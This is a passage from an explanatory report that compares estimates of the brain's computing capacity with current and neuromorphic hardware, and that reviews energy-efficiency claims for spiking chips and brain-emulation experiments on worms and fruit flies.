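There are also good reasons to think that the method overestimates. Carlsmith applies it to the V100, a graphics chip with about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors that each switch up to 10⁹ times a second. Counting one operation per switch gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but the chip performs only about 10¹⁴, so an investigator who did not know how it worked would overestimate its capacity by a factor of 200,000. The method could overestimate the brain's capacity in a similar way, because the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons often varies along only about ten independent dimensions. The neurons may be unreliable parts that represent the same few quantities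 many times over, and a computer would not need the duplication.

Carlsmith found it plausible that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain. He thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at under 10%. These are one person's judgments, and he warns that the experts he reached may have leaned towards low figures. Many earlier estimates in or near this range use the same multiplication, so their agreement adds little support.

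The research group AI Impacts (2015) compared how fast brains and computers move information between their parts, to avoid counting operations. If the brain has the same ratio of communication to arithmetic as those computers, it performs between 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. However, there is no particular reason to expect the brain to have that ratio, since its parts sit much closer to their memory than a computer's do.

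### Simulating the biology in more detail

Anyone who thinks that these models leave out something essential can ask for more biological detail. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, estimated the computing that an emulation would need at different levels. The participants in their workshop considered three levels most plausible, which AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reproduces along with the earliest years in which Sandberg and Bostrom projected that a million dollars would buy enough computing:

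| Level of detail | What the simulation follows | FLOP/s | Year, from the supercomputer trend | Year, from the commodity-computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | Neurons, synapses and the timing of spikes | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrophysiology | Electrical currents within each neuron | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| Metabolome | Concentrations of chemicals as well | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |

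The full list runs from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for a model that averages over groups of neurons, to 10⁴³, for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. Even the lowest estimate is uncertain, since Carlsmith points out that the method used for the rest of the list would raise it to about 10¹⁹.

These are estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a brain's biology on a digital computer, which can be far more than is needed to do what the brain does. Simulating every molecule in a pocket calculator would take an enormous computer, even though the calculator only does arithmetic. Detailed estimates matter to anyone who wants to copy a particular brain without knowing what can safely be left out, but they are much weaker evidence about how much computing power an ordinary AI system would need.

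### How complicated is one neuron?

The strongest evidence for a high figure comes from David Beniaguev and colleagues, who asked how large an artificial network has to be to imitate a single neuron. They published their results in the journal *Neuron* in 2021, and Carlsmith discusses the 2020 preprint. They fed random patterns of input to more than a thousand synapses on a detailed computer model of a pyramidal neuron, one of the large cells of the cortex. They then trained networks to predict the model's voltage and spikes to the millisecond. A network with seven layers and 128 channels per layer did this very accurately.

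Most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptor, a type of receptor at the synapses whose effect on the cell depends on the cell's voltage. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the receptor's effect from the model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

The seven-layer network performs roughly ten million multiplications and as many additions to predict one millisecond of a neuron's activity, or about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. For 10¹¹ neurons, the total is 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range. This estimate treats every neuron as a pyramidal cell, but about 80% of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, where most are small cells with relatively few synapses. Counting only the roughly 16 billion neurons in the cortex reduces the total to about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

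Beniaguev and colleagues expected that a smaller network might be enough. It is also unclear whether the brain's abilities depend on the exact voltages and spike times that their network predicts. And something can be hard to predict without doing much useful computation. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to forecast but can't be used as one. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a good test, teaching a living neuron a task that a network the size of theirs can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that single neurons are far more capable than the simple models assume.

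### The Landauer limit

Physics gives a rough ceiling. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At the brain's 310 kelvin that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain uses about 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most

20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

An ordinary arithmetic operation takes two numbers and leaves one, so with 8-bit numbers it erases at least eight bits. An ideal computer using as much power as the brain could therefore perform at most about 9 × 10²⁰ such operations per second. With the circuits that current chips use for multiplication, the limit falls to about 10¹⁹.

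The limit applies only to erased bits, and the brain need not compute using ordinary arithmetic. In principle, a machine can perform almost any computation while erasing very little, by keeping enough information to run each step backwards. Matching the brain could therefore take more FLOP/s than the limit suggests. Most of the physicists and computer scientists Carlsmith asked thought this unlikely, because the brain is warm and noisy and seems to erase information constantly. Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that neurons and synapses use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the minimum energy thermodynamics requires for the information they handle. If that holds across the brain, the brain handles only about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ bits per second.

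The estimate of 2 × 10²¹ from single neurons exceeds the limit for an ideal 8-bit computer running on 20 watts, and the metabolome estimate is thousands of times higher still. Either the brain computes in a way very unlike arithmetic or, as seems more likely, these figures include much work that contributes nothing to thought.

### Running a mind and training one

Current hardware has passed most of these figures. The V100 performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and cost about $10,000 in 2020. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, performs 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Nvidia's H100 chip, from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which is Carlsmith's central estimate for a whole brain. AI companies have built clusters of more than 100,000 such chips. At full speed, 100,000 of them perform 10²⁰ operations per second, which is a thousand times the top of his range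 but below the highest estimate from single neurons.

A machine also needs enough memory. Storing the strength of every synapse at one byte each would take 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ bytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the synapses alone would fill between 1,250 and 12,500 chips. A single chip that matches the brain in operations per second may therefore have far too little memory to run a model of it. In a large brain simulation, the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich could not store the synapses, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

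Training a capable system takes far more computation than running it once, because training involves running it many times. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one image but took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

The brain also has to learn. If it performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and takes 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, to become a skilled adult, it uses 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. A cluster running at 10²⁰ FLOP/s could perform that much computation in about three hours. If the brain performs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the cluster would need less than two weeks. These estimates assume that the machine learns as much from each experience as a child does, but current methods generally need far more examples. They also leave out everything that evolution built into the brain before birth. The research group Epoch AI estimates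 that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023, which is 20 times the total for a brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. GPT-4 could produce more facts than any person but was worse than most people at many ordinary tasks.

Hardware parity has at least two dates, one for running a human-level system and one for training it. A computer that can run such a system is of little use to people who lack the resources to train one. Once someone has trained one, though, the cluster used for training can run many copies.

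### Moravec's dates

Enough time has passed to check Moravec's forecasts. In the 1980s, using his estimate of 10¹³ operations per second, he expected a $10,000 computer to match the brain's computing capacity by about 2020 or 2030. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, he used the higher figure of 10¹⁴ and expected cheap machines to reach it in the 2020s. The fastest supercomputers of 1998 performed a few times 10¹² instructions per second and cost tens of millions of dollars, so his forecast required a very large fall in the price of computing.

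Moravec was right about arithmetic speed. The V100 reached his higher figure for about $10,000 by 2020, at the early end of both forecasts. The comparison somewhat favors the chip, because its figure counts simple, low-precision operations done in parallel, whereas Moravec counted the instructions of a general-purpose computer. The price also excludes the rest of the machine. Sandberg and Bostrom's supercomputer trend was less accurate. A million dollars bought about 100 V100s in 2020, or 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a hundredth of what the trend projected for 2019.

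No program running on one V100 in 2020 matched people across most cognitive tasks. AI improved very quickly in the following years, but the most capable systems were trained on thousands of chips at once. Moravec's method predicted the price of computing well but was much worse at predicting what people would be able to do with it at that price.

### Is processing power enough?

The psychologist Steven Pinker made this objection in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008, writing that sheer processing power is not "a pixie dust" that magically solves every problem. Someone could know how many operations per second the brain performs and still not know how to write the program.

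Moravec and Kurzweil both accepted that software was necessary, but Moravec argued that faster hardware makes the software easier to find. He said that AI programs had improved about as fast as the computers available to researchers. In his own field, robotics, researchers worked with about one million instructions per second until 1990. By the middle of the decade they had a hundred times as much, and their robots began to succeed at tasks such as driving long distances. This correlation suggests that hardware helped, but researchers also gained experience and better methods in those years, so it does not isolate the effect of hardware.

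Machine learning supports a stronger version of the reply. A large language model acquires its rules for answering questions through training rather than from programmers, so computing power produces part of the software directly. Cheap computing also lets researchers try many more designs. Pinker's point still holds, because someone has to invent a training method that works and find suitable data for it, but it is a weaker objection to machine learning than it was to programs that people wrote by hand.

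The objection still mostly holds for brain emulation. Scientists have had a map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, and computers are easily fast enough to simulate so few cells, but as of Carlsmith's report nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. More data may not be enough either. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor, in which they could observe and alter any part. The methods found interesting patterns but did not reveal how the chip processes information.

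If software turns out to be the obstacle, its late arrival could make the change more abrupt. The Foresight Institute post discusses what would happen if someone discovered the missing idea in AI when the computing power to run a human-level mind was already cheap and plentiful. Writers on AI call this situation a hardware overhang. The first human-level system could then run in thousands of copies or at many times human speed without waiting for better chips. An overhang is possible only if running the system takes much less computing power than is available, so the difference between 10¹⁵ and 10²¹ FLOP/s matters even if computers are certain to reach both eventually.

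## Neuromorphic and other unconventional hardware: what has been built and measured

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, while the data centres that train leading AI systems draw many megawatts. Engineers who build neuromorphic chips try to narrow that gap by copying parts of the brain's physical organisation, and they also hope to exploit the speed of electronics. Narrowing the gap would greatly weaken Thagard's objection that copied or sped-up minds would need too much energy.

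### How a neuromorphic chip works

A graphics processor (GPU) runs an ordinary neural network by fetching a large table of weights from memory, multiplying it by a list of inputs and writing the results back. It performs thousands of multiplications at once, but moving the numbers often takes more energy than multiplying them. By default, it multiplies every weight by its input, even when the input is zero.

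A neuromorphic chip has many small cores, and each core stores the weights and current state of its own neurons. Many of these chips use some version of the integrate-and-fire neuron, which Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*, describe. In each time step, the core does the following for a neuron:

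1. It adds up the weights of the connections on which a spike has just arrived.
2. It adds this total to the neuron's stored voltage.
3. It compares the voltage with a threshold.
4. If the voltage has passed the threshold, it sends out a spike and resets the voltage. Otherwise it sends nothing.

Suppose a neuron has a threshold of 1.0 and three inputs with weights 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The first input spikes in step one and raises the voltage to 0.5, so the neuron does not fire. The other two spike in step two and raise the voltage to 1.2, so the neuron fires. The core only had to add the weights, not multiply them, because a spike always has a value of 1.

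A spike travels across the chip as a short message with an address, and the core that receives it looks up the weights it needs. A silent input sends no message, so no core fetches a weight for it. A silent neuron therefore uses little power, but it still uses some because transistors leak current and the core may have to update its voltage.

### From the silicon retina to billion-neuron machines

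Carver Mead, an engineer at Caltech, launched the field in 1990 with a paper on "neuromorphic electronic systems". He had noticed that transistors carrying very small currents behave somewhat like the channels in a nerve cell's membrane, so a few of them could imitate a neuron directly. He and Misha Mahowald used such analogue circuits to build a silicon retina. Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues (2025) put the retina's size at 2,500 neurons in *Neuromorphic computing at scale*, a review in *Nature*.

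Most later designers chose digital circuits, which are easier to manufacture reliably and to program. IBM's TrueNorth chip of 2014 had a million neurons, and the largest system made from it had 67 million. The University of Manchester's SpiNNaker instead used about a million small general-purpose processors that simulate neurons in software and exchange spikes over a special network. Intel's Loihi, from 2018, added circuits that let connections change while the chip is running, so it can learn without a separate training computer.

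The largest recent machines have billions of neurons. The table also includes BrainScaleS-2, a small analogue chip from Heidelberg University.

| System | Date | Neurons | Synapses | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hala Point (Intel) | Announced April 2024 | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | 2,600 W at most |
| Darwin Monkey (Zhejiang University) | Unveiled August 2025 | Over 2 billion | Over 100 billion | 2,000 W in typical use |
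| SpiNNaker2 (SpiNNcloud) | In a chart of January 2025 | 5.2 billion | Depends on the program | – |
| BrainScaleS-2 (Heidelberg) | Described in 2022 | 512 per chip | About 131,000 per chip | – |
| Human brain | | 86 billion | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 20 W |

Intel put 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in a case the size of a microwave oven and delivered it to Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico (Intel, 2024). Zhejiang University built Darwin Monkey from 960 chips and gives only a per-chip synapse count of over 100 million. The total synapse count comes from Xinhua, the Chinese news agency, via insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025). The SpiNNaker2 figure is the least certain, because Kudithipudi and colleagues give it in a chart that mixes machines already built with recently announced ones. They expected systems with more than 10 billion neurons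 by 2026.

BrainScaleS-2 is far smaller, but its neurons are physical circuits whose voltages change about 1,000 times as fast as those of living cells. The chip is the clearest example of the speed advantage that Kurzweil and others expected from electronics, though so far only in very small networks.

### How far they fall short of a brain

The human brain has about 75 times as many neurons as Hala Point and about 43 times as many as Darwin Monkey. It has 800 to 8,000 times as many synapses as Hala Point and 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as Darwin Monkey. Hala Point averages about 110 synapses per neuron, compared with at least 1,200 in the brain. The shortfall in synapses matters because a network stores most of what it has learned in the strengths of its connections.

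A neuromorphic machine with as many synapses as the brain would need between 780 and 7,800 Hala Points and draw 2 to 20 megawatts, which is 100,000 to a million times the brain's power. Intel says Hala Point can run its full network at up to 20 times biological speed. Even at that speed, the machine would use at least 5,000 times as much energy as the brain for the same activity. These power demands would not prevent someone from building one such machine, but they would be an obstacle to running thousands.

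None of these ratios measures how close a machine is to human thought. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, mostly in the cerebellum. A machine's neuron count also describes only the size of the network it can hold, trained or not. Ordinary computers already hold larger networks. *Živčne procesne enote*, in the Slovenian computing magazine Monitor, puts the largest language models at about a trillion parameters, roughly eight times the number of synapses in Hala Point.

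Comparisons with animals are even less informative. Intel likens Hala Point's neuron count to that of an owl's brain or a capuchin monkey's cortex, but adds that the machine is not intended for modelling brains. Zhejiang University claims that Darwin Monkey's count approaches a macaque's, although a macaque has about 6.4 billion neurons, around three times as many. The university also reports that Darwin Monkey runs a brain-inspired version of the DeepSeek language model that can reason and solve mathematical problems, and it presents the machine as a step towards AGI. Its announcement includes no test scores and no comparison with DeepSeek on ordinary chips, so it is not evidence that the neuromorphic hardware made the model more capable.

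### Intel's speed and energy claims

Intel claims that Hala Point can perform 20 quadrillion operations per second, at more than 15 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt, while running conventional deep networks. Nvidia's H100 is rated at about 2 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second at 700 watts, or roughly 3 trillion per watt.

According to a footnote in Intel's press release, engineers ran a network that had 14,784 layers of 2,048 neurons each, with 90% of the connections removed. Only about 10% of the neurons were active at a time, and the input was random noise. The test therefore measures how fast the machine can run a very sparse network. It does not show that a useful network would still work well after losing that many connections.

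The release also gives Hala Point's capacity as 380 trillion synaptic operations and 240 trillion neuron operations per second. The headline figure is over 30 times their sum, so it seems to include operations that a dense network would need but that Hala Point skips. Counting them is reasonable in a comparison with a GPU that performs them all, but it overstates the advantage over a GPU running a pruned and compressed network.

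Intel makes a stronger claim for Loihi-based systems in general, saying they can use 100 times less energy than conventional processors and run up to 50 times as fast. It cites a paper on audio and video processing and a 2021 survey of Loihi results in support. In the release, Intel describes the audio and video results as "emerging small-scale edge workloads", meaning small jobs that run on a device near the sensor. These results are evidence that neuromorphic chips can be excellent for certain narrow tasks, but they provide little evidence about large AI models.

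### A language model on Loihi 2

The best-documented test on something closer to mainstream AI is Abreu, Zhu and colleagues' *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025), which adapted a language model with 370 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of many leading models. Its main weights can take only three values (a positive number, its negative, or zero), so the chip can add, subtract or skip each input instead of multiplying. The model also replaces the usual attention mechanism, which draws on the whole preceding text, with a running memory of fixed size, so the computation per word stays the same however long the text is.

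The model has 24 blocks, and Abreu and colleagues put each block on its own Loihi 2 chip. They compared it with ordinary language models of similar size on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots and cameras, and they also ran the same model on an H100. The table gives energy in millijoules (mJ) per token, where a token is a word or part of a word:

| Model and hardware | Writing speed, tokens per second | Energy to write, mJ per token | Energy to read a 500-token text, mJ per token | Energy to read a 16,000-token text, mJ per token |
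|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted model, 24 Loihi 2 chips | 41.5 | 405 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Adapted model, H100 | 13.4 | 10,100 | 6.1 | 0.9 |
| Llama-style 400M model, Jetson | 14.3 | 723 | 11.7 | 11.5 |
| Qwen 500M model, Jetson | 13.4 | 791 | 17.9 | 5.3 |

Loihi 2 wrote almost three times as fast as the Jetson and used a little over half the energy per token. Its measured advantage over the H100 was very large, but Abreu and colleagues tested one request at a time, which leaves most of a large GPU idle because a model must finish each token before starting the next. Companies usually serve many users at once, so one fetch of the weights can be used for many requests. Parallel work also helps when a model reads, because it can process many tokens together. On the longest text, the H100 used a quarter of Loihi 2's energy per token.

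The models on the Jetson also used 16-bit numbers, and compressing them to fewer bits would probably have reduced their energy use. The Loihi 2 figures leave out the layers that convert between tokens and the model's internal numbers. Those layers would have needed about seven more chips.

The Loihi 2 model was also much less capable than the Qwen model on the Jetson. Before adaptation, it averaged 39.6% on six multiple-choice tests of language and common sense, compared with 51.1% for the Qwen model. Guessing would score about 33%. Adaptation did not lower the Loihi 2 model's score. Most of the gap between the two models probably comes from training, since an ordinary model trained the same way as the Loihi 2 model scored only 41.1%.

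From measurements on one chip, Abreu and colleagues estimated that the whole model would use 59 mJ to write a token, but the 24-chip system used 405 mJ, almost seven times as much. They expect further optimisation to bring the figure down towards the estimate. At the density they achieved, about 15 million parameters per chip, a trillion-parameter model would fill 56 Hala Points, or eight if it used every available synapse.

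A test on cleaning up noisy audio gave a similar result. *Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity* (2025) found Loihi 2 at least three times as energy-efficient as a Jetson when both processed sound in real time. According to the paper, the Jetson used 32-bit numbers, and a more compressed version might have done better.

### When do spikes save energy?

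The main dispute over spiking networks in general is about compression. *Is Conventional SNN Really Efficient?* (2023) objected that researchers often compare spiking networks with conventional networks that nobody has optimised to save energy. The fairer comparison is with a quantised network, which uses numbers of only a few bits.

Yan and colleagues compared spiking networks with quantised networks that have the same layout and can represent the same values, so any difference in energy comes from how the networks send and process those values. Many spiking networks represent a number by how many times a neuron fires in a fixed window. With seven time steps, a neuron can fire zero to seven times, which gives eight possible values. A quantised network can represent eight values with three bits and send all three in a single message. In general, the quantised network that matches a spiking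 network with T time steps needs log₂(T + 1) bits, rounded up.

The spiking network saves energy by adding instead of multiplying, but it may have to fetch the same weight again for each spike. Its messages also use more energy per bit, because each one needs an address and its own route across the chip. Yan and colleagues used figures of 3 picojoules per bit for such messages, based on the first Loihi chip, and 0.25 picojoules per bit for data sent in a steady stream.

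Under these assumptions, a spiking network with five time steps saves energy only if fewer than about 5.7% of its inputs spike in an average step. With one step, the limit is about 30%. Yan and colleagues give four steps and a 10% spike rate as typical of well-known designs. Networks like these would use more energy than their twins unless spikes travelled very short distances.

They then trained matched pairs of an image-recognition network called VGG16 and measured how often the neurons were active. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the spiking network had the following results:

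| Time steps | Accuracy | Energy relative to quantised twin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.1% | 0.99 |
| 4 | 90.7% | 1.03 |
| 5 | 91.8% | 1.41 |
| 7 | 93.1% | 2.24 |

The quantised twins were about as accurate as the spiking network, which could match their energy use only by running for so few time steps that its accuracy suffered. Yan and colleagues calculated the energy use from a model of the hardware rather than measuring it on a chip, so the ratios on a real chip could differ. The calculation favoured the spiking network in one respect, by assuming that the chip could reuse each weight across all the time steps without fetching it again.

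*STEP* (2025) found the same problem in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A spiking transformer needed slightly less energy for arithmetic than a quantised one, but more in total when memory access was included.

*Sustainable AI* (2025) is more favourable to spiking networks. It reports that they save energy when each synapse carries fewer than about 0.4 spikes per task, and that some match the accuracy of conventional networks within this limit. This is roughly consistent with Yan and colleagues, whose limit of 5.7% over five steps comes to about 0.3 spikes. The brain may well operate below these limits. At the 0.1 to 1 spike per second that Carlsmith assumes, a neuron would fire only 0.05 to 0.5 times during half a second of perception. Engineers have not yet found a general way to make networks fire this rarely without losing accuracy.

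*Sustainable AI* also argues that comparisons on digital hardware may favour conventional networks, because spiking networks can gain further from analogue circuits. Spiking networks also suit event-based cameras, in which each pixel sends a signal only when its brightness changes. If nothing moves, the camera sends almost no signals and the network does almost no computation. Photographs don't allow this saving, so tests on standard image collections may miss the tasks for which spiking networks are most useful.

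### What the field considers missing

Researchers have tried to settle such disputes with common tests. Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues (2023) proposed *NeuroBench*, a benchmark with two tracks. One scores algorithms on accuracy, memory use and number of operations, regardless of hardware, and the other measures the speed and energy use of complete systems. The tasks include learning new spoken words from a few examples, detecting objects with an event-based camera and predicting a monkey's movements from its brain signals. These are useful tests of efficient sensing and control, but a perfect score would provide very little evidence about human-level reasoning.

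Kudithipudi and colleagues support this effort but report that the field still has no agreed measures and that its existing benchmark datasets are not widely used. Some of these researchers work for Intel and for SpiNNcloud, which sells SpiNNaker2, so they have little reason to exaggerate the field's problems. They write that neuromorphic computing has not yet had its "AlexNet moment", referring to the image-recognition network that persuaded many researchers in 2012 to take deep learning seriously. AlexNet ran on just two GPUs, so a neuromorphic breakthrough might not need a billion neurons.

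Kudithipudi and colleagues also describe a shortage of software. A programmer can move an ordinary network between different makes of chip with standard tools, but a spiking network often has to be rewritten for each platform. No one has proved mathematically that neuromorphic machines have an advantage on an important problem, whereas quantum computing attracted investors partly because of a proven method for factoring large numbers. The human brain shows that efficient intelligence is physically possible, but engineers don't know which of its features they need to copy. Kudithipudi and colleagues ask whether neurons and synapses are the right level to imitate, and they warn that biologically realistic algorithms may not perform best.

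Advocates of neuromorphic hardware think current hardware may be holding back better algorithms. GPUs favour methods that multiply large matrices, so a method suited to brain-like chips may look poor only because nobody has the right machine to run it on. This "hardware lottery" could explain why spiking networks have lagged behind. The explanation is hard to test, though, and researchers can simulate small spiking networks on GPUs, so some sign of a large advantage in learning ability should have appeared in those simulations.

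### Memristors, light and quantum computers

Other devices perform the arithmetic of neural networks in unusual physical ways. A memristor is a component whose electrical resistance can store a weight. When input voltages are applied to a grid of memristors, the output currents are the weighted sums, so the multiplication happens in the memory. A memristor chip called NeuRRAM recognised CIFAR-10 images with about 86% accuracy in 2022, but Kudithipudi and colleagues note that variation between devices makes large models difficult. TRT Haber's *Bilim insanları beyin hızında çalışan çip geliştirdi* describes a different chip that also computes inside its memory. It reconstructed the surface of the brain's cortex from scans up to 478 times as fast as an Nvidia A100, but this is one specialised task. Photonic chips multiply using light. In 2025 the company Lightmatter reported in *Nature* that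 one had run standard image and language networks almost as accurately as electronic chips, performing 65.5 trillion operations per second on about 80 watts. That is less than a trillion per watt, so it did not yet beat a good GPU on energy efficiency. The evidence for quantum computers is weakest. In 2024 Joseph Bowles and colleagues at the quantum computing company Xanadu used simulations to compare 12 popular quantum learning methods with ordinary ones on small classification problems, and the ordinary methods generally did better.

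### Mortal computation

Analogue hardware may save much more energy, but Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, has argued that the savings involve a trade-off. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), he pointed out that digital computers use a lot of energy to make every chip behave identically. A circuit has to keep each 0 clearly distinct from each 1, and factories have to make billions of transistors very precisely. This uniformity lets people run the same program on any suitable machine. A trained network is therefore immortal in the sense that its weights can outlive the computer that produced them.

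An analogue chip, in which voltages and currents vary smoothly, could do the same arithmetic with much less power. But no two such chips would behave exactly alike. Hinton suggested letting each chip learn to use its own quirks, much as a brain does. The usual training method, backpropagation, suits this poorly because it needs an exact description of the network's calculations. Hinton therefore proposed a method in which the network is trained on both real and made-up examples, and each layer adjusts its own weights to respond strongly to the real ones and weakly to the others. The method worked on small problems, but it was somewhat slower than backpropagation and did slightly worse on new examples.

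The weights learned by such a chip would be of little use to any other chip, so what it had learned would be lost when it failed. Hinton calls this mortal computation. The chip could still train a successor through distillation, in which the successor learns from examples paired with the first chip's answers. Those answers can carry more information than a simple label, since choosing one of 1,024 categories conveys 10 bits, whereas giving a probability for every category conveys 1,023 separate numbers. But distillation is much slower than copying the weights, and the successor may not learn everything the first chip had learned.

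Mortal computation would help machines match the brain's energy use, but it would remove several of the advantages that Genewein and colleagues expect will let machines surpass people. An analogue mind could run fast, but nobody could back it up exactly, move it to a better machine or merge what thousands of copies had learned. Self-improvement would also be slower, because each new system would have to spend time learning from the last.

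This trade-off does not apply to Hala Point, Darwin Monkey or SpiNNaker2, whose digital circuits allow exact copying but require the energy that Hinton hoped to save. The NeuRRAM team took an intermediate approach. They trained networks on ordinary computers, allowed for the chip's errors during training, and then transferred the weights. Engineers could use this approach to keep an exact digital master copy of a model and run analogue versions that use less energy but each behave slightly differently. Nobody has yet shown that this works for a large language model.

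## Brain simulation and emulation experiments

A machine can hold billions of artificial neurons without copying any brain, because the connections between them need not match those in any animal. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) follows Sandberg and Bostrom in distinguishing simulation from emulation. A simulation reproduces a system's outputs by any internal process, while an emulation reproduces them through the same internal causes, at a chosen level of detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would have the memory or would report that it was missing.

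The emulation argument depends on the stricter kind of model. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a website by Zanichelli and colleagues, defines a minimal emulation as one that includes nearly all of a brain's neurons and an accurate map of their connections, distinguishes cell types, and runs on the timescale of spikes. Such a model may still be inaccurate, so researchers also have to compare it with the living animal.

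### Recording, mapping and modelling

To build an emulation, researchers have to record the brain's activity, map its wiring, and combine the two in a model that controls a body.

Most large recordings use calcium imaging. Researchers genetically modify neurons so that they glow when calcium enters them, which happens when they fire. The method can record about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex at once, but at that scale it samples each neuron only about twice a second, which is too slow to separate individual spikes. Electrodes can time spikes to the millisecond, but they usually reach only hundreds or a few thousand neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues found no experiment that had recorded single spikes from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once.

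To map a brain's wiring, researchers preserve the dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The resulting map, or connectome, shows little about the molecules at each synapse, which help determine how strongly one neuron affects another.

Modellers then choose equations for the neurons and synapses and use recordings to set the unknown values. They can connect the model to a simulated or robotic body, so that its output affects its sensory input, and compare the resulting behaviour with the animal's.

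| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Largest recordings of single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | Complete, in about ten datasets | About half the neurons |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way in 2025 | About 80% of the brain, roughly once a second |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete | About the top third of the brain |
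| Mouse | About 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million neurons, twice a second |
| Human | About 86 billion | Less than 0.0001% of the brain | About 100 neurons from one probe, during surgery |

### The worm

The worm, whose first connectome dates from 1986, should be the easiest case. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began around 2011, set out to simulate the whole animal, from the currents in its cells to its movements. Its developers had electrical measurements for only a few of the worm's ion channels, the pores that carry those currents, so they borrowed many values from other species. The simulated worm can crawl. In the version OpenWorm described in 2018, however, signals passed only from the neurons to the body, so the worm couldn't respond to its surroundings.

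BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, simulates a worm's brain and body interacting with their surroundings in a closed loop. Its 136 detailed neurons drive a body with 96 muscles, and the simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical as a real one does. The researchers checked five of the neurons against electrical recordings and estimated the rest by grouping similar cells. They also adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from living worms, so the resemblance is partly a result of the fitting. The model covers fewer than half of the worm's neurons and one kind of behaviour.

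An experiment on living worms helps explain why the connectome has not been enough. Francesco Randi and colleagues (2023) used light to activate single neurons and measured how others responded, across 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often did not travel as the wiring suggested, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that included neuropeptides, an important class of these chemicals.

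As many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can also differ between two worms of the same age and sex. This variation makes it harder to combine measurements from different animals, but it suggests that a model may be able to behave like a worm without getting every connection right.

Other researchers have trained ordinary neural networks to predict a worm's brain activity from its recent activity, without modeling its biology. Quilee Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained theirs on recordings from 284 worms and got good predictions for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate, from the rate at which more data improved the predictions, that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. These networks are simulations rather than emulations, since nothing in them corresponds to particular synapses.

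### The fruit fly

The fly provides the best evidence that wiring alone can reveal a lot about how a brain works. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a connectome of the brain of an adult female fly, which has 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synapses. Correcting the software's tracing by hand took about 33 person-years.

Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a working model the same year. They represented each of about 127,400 neurons as a simple integrate-and-fire unit and based the strength of each connection on its number of synapses. They used software predictions of which chemical each neuron releases to decide whether it excites or inhibits other cells. They fitted only one number, a scaling factor for all the synapses, so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors 100 times a second would produce about 80% of the maximum firing in a neuron that extends the proboscis,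 the fly's feeding tube.

The researchers then activated or silenced neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on living flies. Most tests concerned feeding and antenna grooming. The model was right in 91% of 164 comparisons, and it correctly predicted that one little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding.

This is an impressive result for a model with one fitted number, although feeding and grooming are short, well-studied circuits, and the researchers had tuned the model on feeding. Unlike a living fly's neurons, the model's neurons are silent until stimulated. The model also leaves out learning, hunger and the direct electrical connections between neurons. It had no body, so it reproduced the activity of the neurons that control feeding and grooming, not the movements.

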